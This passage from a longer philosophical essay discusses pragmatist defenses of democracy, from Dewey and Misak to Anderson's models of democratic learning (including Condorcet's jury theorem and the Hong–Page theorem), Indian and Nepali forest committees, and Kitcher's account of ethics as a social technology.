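Dewey answered Niebuhr in a 1934 article, "Intelligence and Power", and returned to the subject in *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935). According to Festenstein, Dewey wrote in the article that politics can sink into dogma backed by custom, the play of class interests, or brute force. In the book, he argued that nobody could say intelligence had failed in social affairs, because no society had yet used the full resources of experimental science to deal with its conflicts.

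Dewey also conceded that the interests of financiers, who profited from scarcity, really did clash with those of idle workers and hungry consumers. He thought such a clash turns violent when people fail to bring it into the open, where they can judge each side's claims by the interests of the great majority. Dewey dedicated *Liberalism and Social Action* to Addams, and in it he affirmed that labor and capital were in conflict, a claim he had taken back in his letter to her four decades earlier.

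By then Dewey did not think talking was enough. He described "discussion and dialectic" as "weak reeds" for reorganizing a society, and he supported strikes and new political parties. He accepted force in one case, when a majority has chosen to try a major social change and a minority uses force to prevent it. That exception does not help minorities or people without a vote, who are often the ones a norm hurts most.

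Dewey came close to Niebuhr's diagnosis in the second edition of *Ethics*, published in the same year as Niebuhr's book. He wrote that people in authority find it hard not to suppose that whatever they want is right, as long as they have the power to enforce it. Even with the best intentions, they are likely to be cut off from the real needs of others, so ignorance adds to the dangers of selfishness. In another passage, which Festenstein quotes, Dewey wrote that "all special privilege narrows the outlook of those who possess it" and that the privileged blame other people's misery on laziness or improvidence.

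These remarks concede most of what Niebuhr said about why the powerful do not listen. If the powerful treat every complaint as a sign of the complainer's bad character, more complaints will only confirm what they already think, whereas complaints could teach people who were merely uninformed. Festenstein points out that, on Dewey's account, self-serving beliefs survive partly because they protect their holders' privilege and partly because nobody challenges them. More contact between the classes would then not be enough to remove these beliefs.

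Dewey could deny that power only decides who wins. If authority makes people ignorant, a challenge to it may also inform them. The political theorist Alex Livingston, whom Festenstein cites, thinks that, on Dewey's principles, coercion can serve democracy when it provokes an inquiry without settling the result. A strike to make Pullman accept arbitration would meet this standard, but one to dictate the rents would not. The distinction is useful, although people strong enough to force an inquiry can often influence its findings too.

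Pullman had no reason to listen in 1894. He was sure he was right, and he could wait. A stronger union might have made him cut the rents, but he could have gone on thinking his workers ungrateful and raised the rents again as soon as the union weakened. Neither Dewey nor Niebuhr explained how people who give way under pressure come to believe they were wrong. Anderson later looked for an explanation in the history of abolition, where slaveholders and their allies had heard the arguments against slavery for decades and had strong reasons to ignore them.

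## The argument that an inquirer may exclude no one, from 2000

Dewey assumed that everyone affected by a norm has a part in testing it, but a slaveholder could reject that assumption. In *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), Cheryl Misak tried to show that he cannot reject it consistently. She argued that anyone who believes anything thereby acquires a duty to take other people's experience seriously. Her argument appeals to the fact that the slaveholder has beliefs, rather than to equality or human rights, which he would deny. She started from the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, the American scientist and philosopher who originated pragmatism.

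### Peirce on doubt and belief

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), described a belief as a habit that guides action when the occasion arises. He saw doubt as an uncomfortable state that people struggle to escape, and he called this struggle inquiry. He thought nobody could start an inquiry just by writing down a question, because inquiry requires "a real and living doubt".

If people only want to settle their opinions, they could pick one and cling to it, which Peirce called the method of tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce already held the true view and, as he was no expert in economics, might fall for fallacies. Peirce thought tenacity fails in practice because a stubborn man keeps meeting people who disagree with him, and in some saner moment it occurs to him that their opinions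 may be as good as his own.

A state can try to prevent such doubts by teaching one doctrine and punishing all others. Peirce thought this method of authority had worked far better than tenacity, in some cases for centuries. But no government can control opinion on every subject, and some people notice that other countries and other ages have believed different things. They realize that they hold their own views only because of their upbringing, and they begin to doubt them. Believing whatever seems agreeable to reason works no better, since tastes in ideas change like fashions. Peirce concluded that people need a method that lets something independent of their thinking settle their beliefs, so that anyone with enough experience who reasoned well would reach the same conclusion. He called this the method of science.

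Peirce did not build a political theory on this, and he did not claim to have refuted the stubborn man. He wrote that it would be "an egotistical impertinence" to call the man irrational, because the man does not aim to be rational.

### From having a belief to hearing everyone

Misak took from Peirce an account of what truth amounts to in practice. A true belief is one that inquiry could not improve on, because no experience or argument would ever defeat it. Her argument then runs roughly as follows, adapting the summary in *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy*, a later paper that defends part of it:

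1. Anyone who believes something takes it to be true.
2. A true belief would stand up to all the experience and argument that people could bring against it.
3. So anyone who believes something ought to expose it to experience and argument, and to revise it if it fails.
4. Other people have experiences and arguments that the believer lacks, and any of these might defeat the belief.
5. So the believer must take everyone's experience seriously, including that of people he or she despises.
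6. That requires a society with free speech, free association and democratic government.

Robert Talisse, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, starts from features of belief that he thinks people can confirm in their own case. Talisse (2010), in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)*, borrows an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "I believe that it's raining, but it's not." This could be true of someone, but nobody can believe it of themselves. Talisse also asks his readers to try to believe that he has exactly 27 dollars in his left pocket. They can't do it at will, and find themselves looking for a reason to think it true. His version has five steps:

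1. People who believe something aim at the truth, since they cannot knowingly go on believing what they judge to be false.
2. They also see themselves as responding to reasons, since they cannot believe at will.
3. Responding properly to reasons means testing a belief against the widest possible range of reasons and experiences.
4. People can do this only where they have free speech, protected dissent, open debate and access to the institutions that make decisions.
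5. So everyone who has beliefs has reason to support democracy, whatever their moral or religious views.

Talisse cares about the last clause because he thinks Dewey's defense of democracy depended on an ideal of human growth that reasonable people can reject. An atheist and a devout Catholic may disagree about what makes a good life, but both have beliefs.

### The case of Carl Schmitt

Misak's test case is Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought politics rested on the distinction between friend and enemy. He rejected pluralism and denied that political aims must be held to a standard of truth. Misak thought other defenders of democracy had no good reply to him. The American philosopher John Rawls started from the idea that society is a cooperative venture, which Schmitt did not accept. Richard Rorty, a pragmatist like Misak, denied that there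 was any objective truth in politics, so he could not say that Schmitt was mistaken.

Misak replies that if Schmitt claims his view is correct, he is committed to its standing up to experience, including the experience of the people he wants to exclude. Ignoring them because of who they are would be "a very bad means for arriving at true and rational beliefs". If he doesn't claim that his view is correct, he has given nobody a reason to agree with him. Misak thought nearly everyone does claim to be correct, even Nazis and people who think the Earth is flat. Festenstein (2021), in *The pragmatist demos and the boundary problem*, points out that she did not expect the argument to persuade someone like Schmitt, only to show why he should be persuaded.

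The same reply works against some slaveholders. If a planter says that slavery is good for his slaves, they are in the best position to refute him. But their testimony cannot refute a planter who says only that he enjoys being rich and has the guns to stay rich. Misak's argument therefore applies only to people who try to justify themselves, though most people with power do try.

### Whether moral experience is evidence

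Misak conceded that moral beliefs do not usually predict observations the way scientific beliefs do. She required only that they be responsive to something. When people deliberate about what is valuable, she wrote, all they have to go on is what they see as valuable, refined by reflection and other people's arguments.

Rydenfelt, in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, objects that this stretches the word "experience" too far. If the word covers anything a belief might respond to, it covers visions and scripture, and a man who consults only scripture is responding to experience. Misak could rule out visions and scripture, but she would then be relying on a view of good evidence that this man does not share.

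Dewey's idea that a norm is a prediction about how people will find life under it gives her a partial answer. The nursing home's managers cannot say that the assistants find the sick-leave rule acceptable while treating what the assistants say about it as irrelevant. But someone who thinks that certain people's suffering does not matter makes no such prediction, and Rydenfelt's objection seems right in that case.

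### Whether the stubborn have beliefs

Misak held that a view is not a genuine belief if the person holding it would keep it whatever the evidence. Rydenfelt replies that Peirce never said this. Peirce treated tenacity and authority as ways of arriving at beliefs, and even admired tenacity for its simplicity and directness.

Rydenfelt thinks Misak must choose between two positions that she had criticized in others. She can define belief so that only people who are open to others' experience have beliefs, but Schmitt can then say that he doesn't care about having "beliefs" in her sense. She had accused the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas of a similar trick, because he defined communication so narrowly that everyone who communicates counts as accepting democratic norms. Alternatively, she can say that nearly everyone wants beliefs that will stand up to experience. But she had argued against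 Rawls that even if everyone shares an idea, it doesn't follow that they ought to share it.

Talisse has answered a similar objection from Festenstein, who imagined a fundamentalist accepting a religious authority without thinking she has reasons to. Talisse doubts there are many such people, since most fundamentalists are eager to give their reasons. He invites readers to try saying of themselves, "I believe this, but I always lose fair arguments about it with competent opponents." A person can be in that position but will find it hard to admit it and still think well of the belief. Talisse observes that stubborn people therefore usually tell themselves stories that discredit those who disagree. This is plausible, but people who tell themselves such stories can accept Misak's duty and still learn nothing.

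The political theorist Eric MacGilvray makes a different objection. According to Zaslow's *Epistemology or Politics?* (2013), MacGilvray thinks that Misak and Talisse build on assertion when a pragmatist account of belief should build on doubt. In his view, people inquire when something makes them doubt, and they don't need to consult everyone about a belief as long as it serves their purposes. Peirce's remark about living doubt supports him. Misak and Talisse replied in 2014 that people have compelling reasons to embrace democratic norms simply because they hold beliefs. Both sides may be right, because MacGilvray is describing what makes people inquire, while Misak and Talisse are describing what people ought to do. For example, a planter may never feel the doubt that would lead him to listen to his slaves, even if he owes them a hearing.

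Zaslow also objects that Misak and Talisse look for a premise outside politics to justify democracy. Pragmatists usually deny that a practice needs such a foundation. Misak could reply that without one she has no answer to Schmitt.

### Discounting what people say

Two people can agree that beliefs must be responsive to evidence but disagree about what counts as evidence. The philosophers Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel call this a deep epistemic disagreement. Michael Bacon, another critic, gives the example of religious fundamentalists who think it dangerous to debate with unbelievers because it might lead them away from the truth. Peirce's friend likewise thought the truth mattered, which is why he wanted Peirce to avoid the newspaper.

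Misak's argument rules out dismissing a whole group before hearing its members, since that protects a belief from a test it might fail. It is less effective against someone who dismisses complaints one at a time. A manager who suspects an assistant of inventing a fever may be right. If he finds a reason to doubt each assistant who complains, he will end up as ignorant as if he had refused to listen, but he can sincerely say that he considered each case.

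Inquirers also have limited time. The political philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller imagine Professor Winifred, a brilliant chemist who always tries to follow the best reasons she has. When antifeminists address her on her way to the laboratory, she refuses to stop or listen, which hardly seems unreasonable. Misak could agree, since she wrote that a pragmatist need not hold that "we must talk with everyone all the time". She thought people could refuse to debate with a follower of Schmitt who will not take others' experience seriously. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* adds that someone can decline to argue with white supremacists and still insist on their right to speak.

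This reply clears Winifred, but it replaces a duty to hear everyone with a duty to let everyone speak. The care assistants need their managers to do more than let them speak. There is good reason to expect more of the managers, since they impose a rule on the assistants, while Winifred imposes nothing on the antifeminists. But Misak's argument doesn't supply that reason, because its premises are only about belief, not power.

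### A hearing or a vote

*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* tests the step to democratic government with an imaginary monarch, King Philo of Peirceton, who admires Peirce. Philo guarantees freedom of speech, assembly and religion, discusses every decision at length with his subjects, and changes his mind when they give him good reasons. But they have no vote, and he can overrule them even if they all disagree with him. Philo already takes everyone's experience seriously, so Misak's argument gives him no reason to step down. Talisse has himself acknowledged that a ruler could treat other people as consultants, whose objections he listens to and may then set aside.

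Lever and Chin (2017), in *Democratic Epistemology and Democratic Morality*, distinguish an epistemic conception of democracy from an epistemic justification of it. Someone might see democratic debate as a way of finding good answers and still believe that people deserve a vote for another reason, such as fairness. Misak and Talisse defend democracy partly because it leads to better decisions, but Gerber (2021), in *Democracy and Epistemic Egalitarianism*, explains that they also regard it as a necessary part of a community whose members treat one another as equals in inquiry. Talisse's reason is that such a community must be able to notice and correct discussions that are going wrong, which he thinks requires elections and equal votes.

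Gerber replies that communities with unequal power can monitor themselves too. Villagers in southern Switzerland have run shared irrigation systems successfully since the thirteenth century, although women there could not vote until 1970. Wikipedia contributors can treat one another as equals in inquiry without having voting rights. The Swiss case is weaker than it looks, because working canals show that the villagers had learned to manage water, but not what the women thought of the rules.

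King Philo is also unusually reliable, because the story stipulates that he will always listen. His subjects cannot make him keep listening, or make his heir listen after him. Votes would give a ruler a lasting reason to listen, as Dewey said of elections. This is a good argument for political equality, but it depends on evidence about how rulers behave. Misak and Talisse wanted an argument that followed from the nature of belief.

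### Who has to be heard

Before people can vote on anything, someone has to decide who may vote. If people settle that by a vote, someone must already have decided who could take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

A pragmatist might say that the argument applies only within existing borders. Festenstein thinks this is arbitrary, because if believers may not ignore people because of their race or gender, it is hard to see why they may ignore them because of their nationality. A pragmatist might also say that foreigners' experience can reach a country through the press, the internet and science even if they are not citizens. Festenstein answers that if foreigners can get a proper hearing without a vote, so can people at home, and then the argument no longer supports democracy. He concludes that any border is permanently open to challenge, though he does not think this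 requires a world government. He leaves open what the argument implies for children, future generations and nonhuman beings.

The difficulty is smaller for someone who thinks the argument supports only the claim that people should be heard. They can say that believers should listen to anyone whose experience bears on the belief, wherever they live. When the belief is a norm, those are above all the people it affects. When the British Parliament debated the slave trade in the 1790s, most of the people who could best describe its effects lived outside Britain.

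### Starting from what people want

*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* tries to establish the duty to listen without any premise about truth. People use beliefs, among other things, to get what they want, which for most people includes staying alive. Each person has limited experience, so anyone with aims should seek evidence from people who have lived differently, both to choose aims and to achieve them. The paper concludes that everyone has reason to support freedom of speech, association and religion. This version of the argument applies to Schmitt even if he says he does not care about truth, because he still wants things.

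But people with aims mainly need useful information. A planter could profit from what his slaves knew about growing sugar, while their opinion of slavery would only hinder him, and letting them meet and talk freely might lead to a revolt. The paper answers that people also need advice about their aims and should not limit where it comes from. This makes sense for someone unsure what to pursue, but a contented planter could decide that the risk was too great. Under Misak's version, he has less excuse for refusing to listen if he claims that slavery is right, because the danger of hearing objections is no evidence that they are false.

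The paper concludes that Misak's argument supports the liberal freedoms but not a democratic political system. That seems right as long as the person addressed claims to be justified. Anyone who says that a norm is right for the people living under it cannot consistently rule out their testimony in advance, and should want them to be free to speak and organize. This partly justifies the premise about who counts, which Dewey took for granted. Kitcher later reached a similar requirement by asking what people would agree on in a discussion that represented everyone affected. Whether people also need equal votes depends partly on what a community fails to learn when it leaves some of them out, a question Anderson took up in 2006.

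## Three models of how a democracy learns, 2006

In *The epistemology of democracy*, Anderson (2006) asked how a democracy finds out which laws and policies solve its problems. She compared three models: a theorem about voting, a theorem about problem solving, and Dewey's view of politics as experiment. She judged each by whether it could explain why democracy benefits from citizens' different experiences, from discussion as well as voting, and from elections and protests that let citizens respond to a decision afterwards.

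### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority decisions. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose also that members vote for the answer they believe, and that their votes are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Then a majority of the group is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

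If five voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is about 34.6%, that exactly four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%. A majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 101 voters the figure rises to about 98%, because the share of correct votes in a large group is usually close to 60%. But when voters are wrong more often than right, a majority is even less reliable than a single voter. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

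A shared bias can do this damage even if voters judge most questions well. Suppose that on four questions out of five each voter has a 65% chance of being right, but on the fifth a common prejudice lowers that chance to 40%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time on every question | Each right 40% of the time on every question | Each right 60% of the time overall, with a shared prejudice on one question in five |
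|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

In the last column, the majority of 101 voters is nearly always right on four questions and nearly always wrong on the fifth. Adding a million voters would not raise its accuracy above 80%. Nobody could detect the problem from the count alone, since a vote of 61 to 40 looks the same whether the voters are well informed or prejudiced.

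Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two main premises of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence, are in tension. People who read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes. A theorist can restore independence by considering one question at a time and holding the voters' shared evidence fixed. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, so the theorist can't assume the voters are better than chance on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem from premises they consider defensible, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. Unlike Condorcet's, their theorem gives education and discussion an important role.

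Anderson's main complaint is that Condorcet's voters are interchangeable. If the nursing home's managers were right as often as the care assistants, the theorem would give no reason to include any assistants in a vote on the sick-leave rule, except to increase the number of voters. The theorem also leaves out discussion, which might make the votes less independent, and it doesn't cover what happens after the vote, when people live with the result.

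### The Hong–Page theorem

In the second model, differences between people do matter. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individual performers. They supported this with a computer simulation and a theorem.

Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 points in a loop and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, with higher points standing for better answers. Each "problem solver" was a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 checks whether the point four steps ahead is higher and moves there if it is. It then does the same with twelve steps and with five, and repeats the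 list until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped.

Grim and colleagues compared the nine solvers with the best individual scores to nine random ones. Over 1,000 loops, the random nine reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the best nine, and won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers were too similar, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. On one loop, all nine used the steps 4 and 12.

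The theorem, with a correction that critics later supplied, requires that:

- all solvers agree which of any two answers is better, and no two answers are equally good;
- no solver ever replaces an answer with a worse one;
- no solver finds the best answer from every starting point;
- whenever the team has not found the best answer, some solver in the pool can improve on the answer it has;
- one solver is better on average than all the others;
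- solvers work in turn, and there is an unlimited supply of copies of each.

If the numbers are large enough, a team drawn at random will then outperform a team of the best.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the theorem wrong as first stated and trivial once corrected. It was wrong because it did not rule out ties, so solvers could move back and forth between two equally good answers, which counted as getting unstuck, and never reach the best one.

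To show that the corrected theorem was trivial, Thompson imagined six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who by assumption always find the best answer together. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same solver. Fifty copies do no better than one, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with just one of them, so it is unsurprising that the six do better. Thompson added that an employer cannot clone job applicants.

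She also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

Grim and colleagues reply that the measure was faulty because it treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Teams they built to cover as many different step sizes as possible beat the random ones, which should not happen if randomness were the cause. They also think the problem of ties is easy to fix. This seems a good defense of the simulation, but it does not make the theorem less trivial.

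The simulation supports only limited conclusions. On a loop with random heights, a solver that does well has mostly been lucky, and its skill does not carry over to the next loop, whereas an expert's skill should carry over at least to similar problems. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the loops so that neighboring points had similar heights, skill carried over, and beyond a certain smoothness the best nine did slightly better than the random nine. The random team regained its lead when solvers could use a wider range of step sizes. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

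Anderson had read Hong and Page as showing that diverse groups of nonexperts do better than experts on many problems, and as supporting democracy over rule by experts. Grim and colleagues name her among the readers who took the result too far. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) rejects the replies to Thompson and points out that the theorem's assumptions oddly imply that the random group always ends up unanimous and correct.

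The theorem assumes that everyone agrees about which answers are better, and for moral questions this is its most damaging assumption. The managers and the assistants might happily work together on fitting the most shifts into a week. But they disagree about whether a cheap rule that brings feverish people to work is better than a costly one that doesn't, and the theorem doesn't apply until they settle that. It also assumes that the solvers accept every improvement at once, whoever finds it, while real groups often ignore a good suggestion because of who made it.

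### Dewey's model

Anderson preferred the third model, which applies Dewey's account of inquiry to a whole democracy. Citizens discuss a problem, vote on a solution, and then test the winning policy as a hypothesis by living under it.

This model needs people with different experiences because a policy affects them differently. No one person can observe all its effects, so people have to share what they observe through discussion. Periodic elections let voters remove officials whose policies have failed. Protest is another form of feedback. People can protest a single rule in the week it starts to harm them, rather than waiting to judge several years of government with one vote.

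Anderson also wanted dissent to continue after the vote. On Condorcet's model, a woman who is outvoted by a large and competent majority has good reason to think she was wrong. On Dewey's model, her objection is a prediction about what will go wrong, and the others should remember it when they see the results. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* cites Anderson as one of those who turned to Dewey because theories that judge democracy by how often it reaches the correct answer tend to treat lasting dissent as error.

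Dewey's model is less precise than Condorcet's theorem, which gives a probability that anyone can challenge by pointing to the premise that fails. Dewey's model gives no estimate of how likely a democracy is to correct a mistake, and no rule for how long it should try a policy or how many protesters should count as evidence against one. People may also disagree about whether a policy has failed.

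Anderson's way of choosing among the models also has a weakness. She favors Dewey's because it gives discussion, diversity and feedback a role, but a model can do that without showing that they improve decisions. A defender of rule by experts would want to see a case in which excluding people made a group's decisions worse.

### Firewood and the forest committees

Anderson's case was community forestry in India and Nepal, where the economist Bina Agarwal had visited 87 sites in 1998 and 1999. In the 1990s both governments began handing the care of local forests to village groups, many of which took over badly degraded land. In most groups a general body of members met once or twice a year, and a committee of about 9 to 15 people met monthly. Together the two bodies decided who could take what from the forest and what fines to impose.

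Women gathered most of the firewood and fodder, and they knew things about the forest that the men did not. In *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour* (2001), Agarwal reports that they could often explain the properties of trees better than men, and knew more about the plants near the village. In Machipada, a village in Gujarat, women who patrolled informally showed her illegal cuttings that the men had missed. Men rarely asked women when to open the forest for cutting grass, but when they did, the women often suggested better times.

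Even so, women usually made up less than 10% of the general body in India's main program. Eight of the 22 Indian states for which Agarwal had information allowed only one member per household, which in practice meant the male head. Women who could join faced other obstacles. Meetings might last four hours in the middle of the day or clash with cooking the evening meal. Custom often required women to sit on the floor or at the back and not to contradict senior male relatives in public. One committee member in Nepal told Agarwal, "They did not listen to me, even when I spoke up."

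The groups then made rules about firewood without the people who collected it. At 45 of the 80 sites Agarwal visited where firewood was available, the groups had banned collecting it. Twenty-one of these groups never opened the forest, and the other 24 opened it for a few days a year. Researchers had earlier found that in some protected areas the time a woman needed to gather one load rose from one or two hours to four or five. Agarwal thought many forests could have supplied more wood without harm.

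The bans were also hard to enforce, because families needed firewood to cook. Women in one Nepali village said they went out at night to steal wood. All-male patrols did not know how to deal with women they caught, who might accuse them of harassment. In one village in Gujarat, women argued with the guard so persistently that he threatened to resign. The committee discussed the problem only after that, and it agreed to open the forest for a few days a year.

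This fits Dewey's model well. The committee's rule produced bad results, the people who suffered them resisted, and the committee revised the rule. Neither theorem accounts for that last argument with the guard. But the men may have learned nothing about the women's needs and just wanted to keep their guard. Agarwal attributes much of the firewood shortage to women's weak bargaining power.

The case is also not a clear failure, because the policy would have counted as a success if judged by tree cover alone. Many of the forests grew back within five to seven years, which was what the groups' male members mainly wanted. The village of Pingot won an award for conservation, but when researchers asked the women there about the forest, they replied, "What forest?", and said the men no longer let them even look at it.

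Agarwal's interviews reveal what the groups overlooked but don't measure how much better the groups would have done with more women. She cites a study of twelve forest councils in which the four strongest all had active women's associations. That sample is small, and a well-run council may make it easier for women to organize.

In an experiment reported in *Gender Quotas Increase the Equality and Effectiveness of Climate Policy Interventions*, Cook, Grillos and Andersson (2019) had 440 forest users in Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania play a game in which groups decided how many trees to cut from a shared forest. They randomly chose half the groups to have at least 50% women. When the researchers offered payments for conservation, these groups conserved more trees than the others and shared the money more equally. In *Progressive gender quotas can make climate policy better*, the researchers attribute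 the effect to the makeup of the whole group rather than to women leaders, and warn that quotas may not always be enough to change meetings that men dominate.

The researchers assigned the quota at random, so the experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of forest councils, but it is weaker evidence for Anderson's claim about knowledge. Cook and colleagues note that in earlier games about dividing money, women were willing to share up to twice as much as men. So the groups with more women may have decided differently because their members wanted different things. Players in a game also have little use for knowing which trees burn well or where the thieves get in.

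## Kitcher's account of ethics as a social technology, 2011

The men on the forest committees judged their rules by how well the trees grew back, while the women needed firewood to cook. Dewey's model does not specify which measure to use. Philip Kitcher proposed a way to decide such questions in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He argued that people invented norms to serve a particular function, and that a change of norms is progress if the new norms serve that function better. To identify the function, he asked why human beings had begun to follow rules.

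### From grooming to rules

Chimpanzees and bonobos live in groups of mixed age and sex, and Kitcher thinks our distant ancestors did too. He argues that animals can live like this only if they have some psychological altruism. In *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), he explains that such an altruist adjusts its wishes, feelings and intentions to those it perceives in others, without expecting to gain by it later. For example, an animal that would want a whole pile of fruit if it were alone might want to leave some for a hungry companion.

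Ape altruism may be weak, extend only to certain companions, or disappear when there is something tempting to grab. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when one group member does not respond to another's wishes or needs as living together requires. A human example is a nursing home manager who can see that an assistant has a fever but still tells her to find someone to cover her shift.

Altruism failures lead to fights, and apes repair the damage by grooming one another. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, quotes Kitcher's figure that some primates groom for three to six hours a day in tense periods. Keeping the peace this way takes a lot of time and works only in small groups.

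Human beings found an easier way to keep the peace when they developed what Kitcher calls normative guidance, the capacity to follow rules. At first it was little more than the ability to tell oneself "Don't do that!" for fear of how others would react. Later, groups added other motives, such as awe of spirits who watched them and pride in belonging to the group. Kitcher thinks a mixture works better than any single motive, because one can take over when another fails. The first rules probably told people to share and not to start fights. He believes that members of a band agreed on them in discussions around the campfire, where they talked as rough equals because the band needed every adult's cooperation.

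Kitcher dates the start of ethics to at least 50,000 years ago, when people had full language, and thinks societies stayed small until about 15,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago, people were writing down elaborate rules that must already have had a long history. His evidence that members of early bands were equals comes mainly from studies of recent hunter-gatherers. The anthropologist Richard Lee, for example, documented the elaborate ways the !Kung of southern Africa keep anyone from rising above the rest.

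There is too little evidence to say how some steps happened, so Kitcher only describes how they could have happened. Archaeologists have found stone tools far from the nearest source of the stone, which suggests that bands traded. Perhaps the rule of sharing made people want more to share, so they divided up the work and then began to trade with neighboring bands. To trade safely, they would have had to extend their ban on violence to outsiders. Kitcher wants to show that people could have widened their norms without a revelation from a god or a special insight into moral truth.

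### Progress without a destination

Kitcher concludes that ethics is a social technology, a set of rules and practices that people invented to solve a problem of living together, which was originally the problem of altruism failures. The first bands would have felt the tension these failures caused without knowing its source, but people can use a technology without understanding the problem it solves.

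Kitcher compares ethics to transport, whose original function was to get people places more quickly and easily. Cars and airplanes do this well, but they created a need for roads, traffic signals, training and insurance. Engineers solved one problem after another without a perfect transport system in mind. In ethics, sharing encouraged people to produce more, which led them to divide the work and develop special skills. Eventually they wanted more from life than food and safety, and ethics acquired the further function of making richer lives possible.

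One of Kitcher's examples of progress is a change in the law of retaliation. Under an early version, if a man killed another man's child, the law required the death of one of the killer's own children. Later codes punished the killer himself. Both laws discouraged murder, but the old one disregarded the wishes of a child who had harmed nobody. The new law remedied that altruism failure, apparently without losing anything. Someone might object that the old law prevented more murders, because a man fears for his child more than for himself. Kitcher would have to treat that as a question of fact, and if it were true, the reform would have weakened deterrence.

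Functions can conflict in other ways too. Faster travel may be more dangerous, and a society that lets its most talented members flourish may neglect the rest. Kitcher thinks people have to discuss which combination of gains and losses to accept. He rejects both the view that a change is progress only if no function suffers and the view that it is progress whenever some function gains.

It is natural to say that the new law was progress because it came closer to the moral truth. Kitcher reverses this and defines truth in terms of progress. Each rule has a matching statement. For example, "Lying is wrong" matches the rule "Don't lie." The statement is true if the rule meets two conditions:

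1. People adopted it in a change that was progress.
2. They would keep it through every further progressive change, however long the series went on.

Kitcher thinks that "Lying is wrong" probably counts as true, allowing for exceptions, because people who live together will always need information from one another. Some moral questions may have no true answer, because two traditions could keep improving forever, each by its own standards, without ever agreeing.

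Kitcher puts progress first because he can't find anyone in history who discovered a moral truth the way Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays. Röntgen saw a screen glow, and the X-rays explained why. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker, felt uneasy when his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave, but he wrote it. Thousands of other people did such things without unease, and nothing marked his reaction as the correct one. He became sure slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers and arguments with its defenders.

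Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, point out that Kitcher credits Woolman with empathy and thinks empathy tends to lead to progress. A moral realist could equally say that it tends to lead to moral truth. Kitcher answered realists in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), published in a special issue of *Analyse & Kritik*. He thinks realists describe moral reality so vaguely that nobody can tell how empathy would detect it.

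### Doubts about the history

Braddock and Rosenberg also argue that norms are far older than Kitcher's story suggests. Early human mothers had many children who depended on adults for years, so they needed help from others. Someone also had to teach toolmaking, and others had to feed the teachers. It took more than a million years to get from a simple hand axe to one with a handle, and Braddock and Rosenberg suspect that people lacked norms for preserving and sharing good ideas rather than the intelligence to think of them. In their view, people needed norms for all of this before altruism failures became a problem.

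Kitcher readily accepted an earlier date, saying 50,000 years was only a minimum. He added that altruism failures were part of every problem on the list, since people who don't support one another can't raise children or make tools together. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues complain that he stretches "altruism failure" to cover nearly any failure to cooperate, and at one point even a failure to develop one's own talents. The complaint is serious because the more the term covers, the less Kitcher says by calling altruism failure the original problem.

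O'Connor and colleagues also doubt the campfire discussions. Models from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread among creatures that interact repeatedly, show that conventions can arise without anyone discussing them. Kitcher replied that these models explain how creatures come to behave well, but not how people came to state rules and judge one another by them. His reply seems fair, although the first rules people stated may have been ones they already followed.

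A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists rival origins for norms, which might have begun as ways to avoid disgusting companions at meals or to keep the group away from poisons and parasites. If so, remedying altruism failures was not the original function of ethics, and Kitcher's standard of progress would lose its basis. A possible history is enough to show that morality needs no supernatural source, but Kitcher needs the actual history to show what morality is for.

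### Curing the disease or treating the symptoms

Allen Buchanan (2012) argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher shifts between two descriptions of the original function of ethics, a problem that would remain even if the history were right. Kitcher sometimes describes the function as remedying altruism failures in order to avoid their harmful social effects, such as fights and the time spent making peace, and sometimes as remedying altruism failures whether or not they have such effects.

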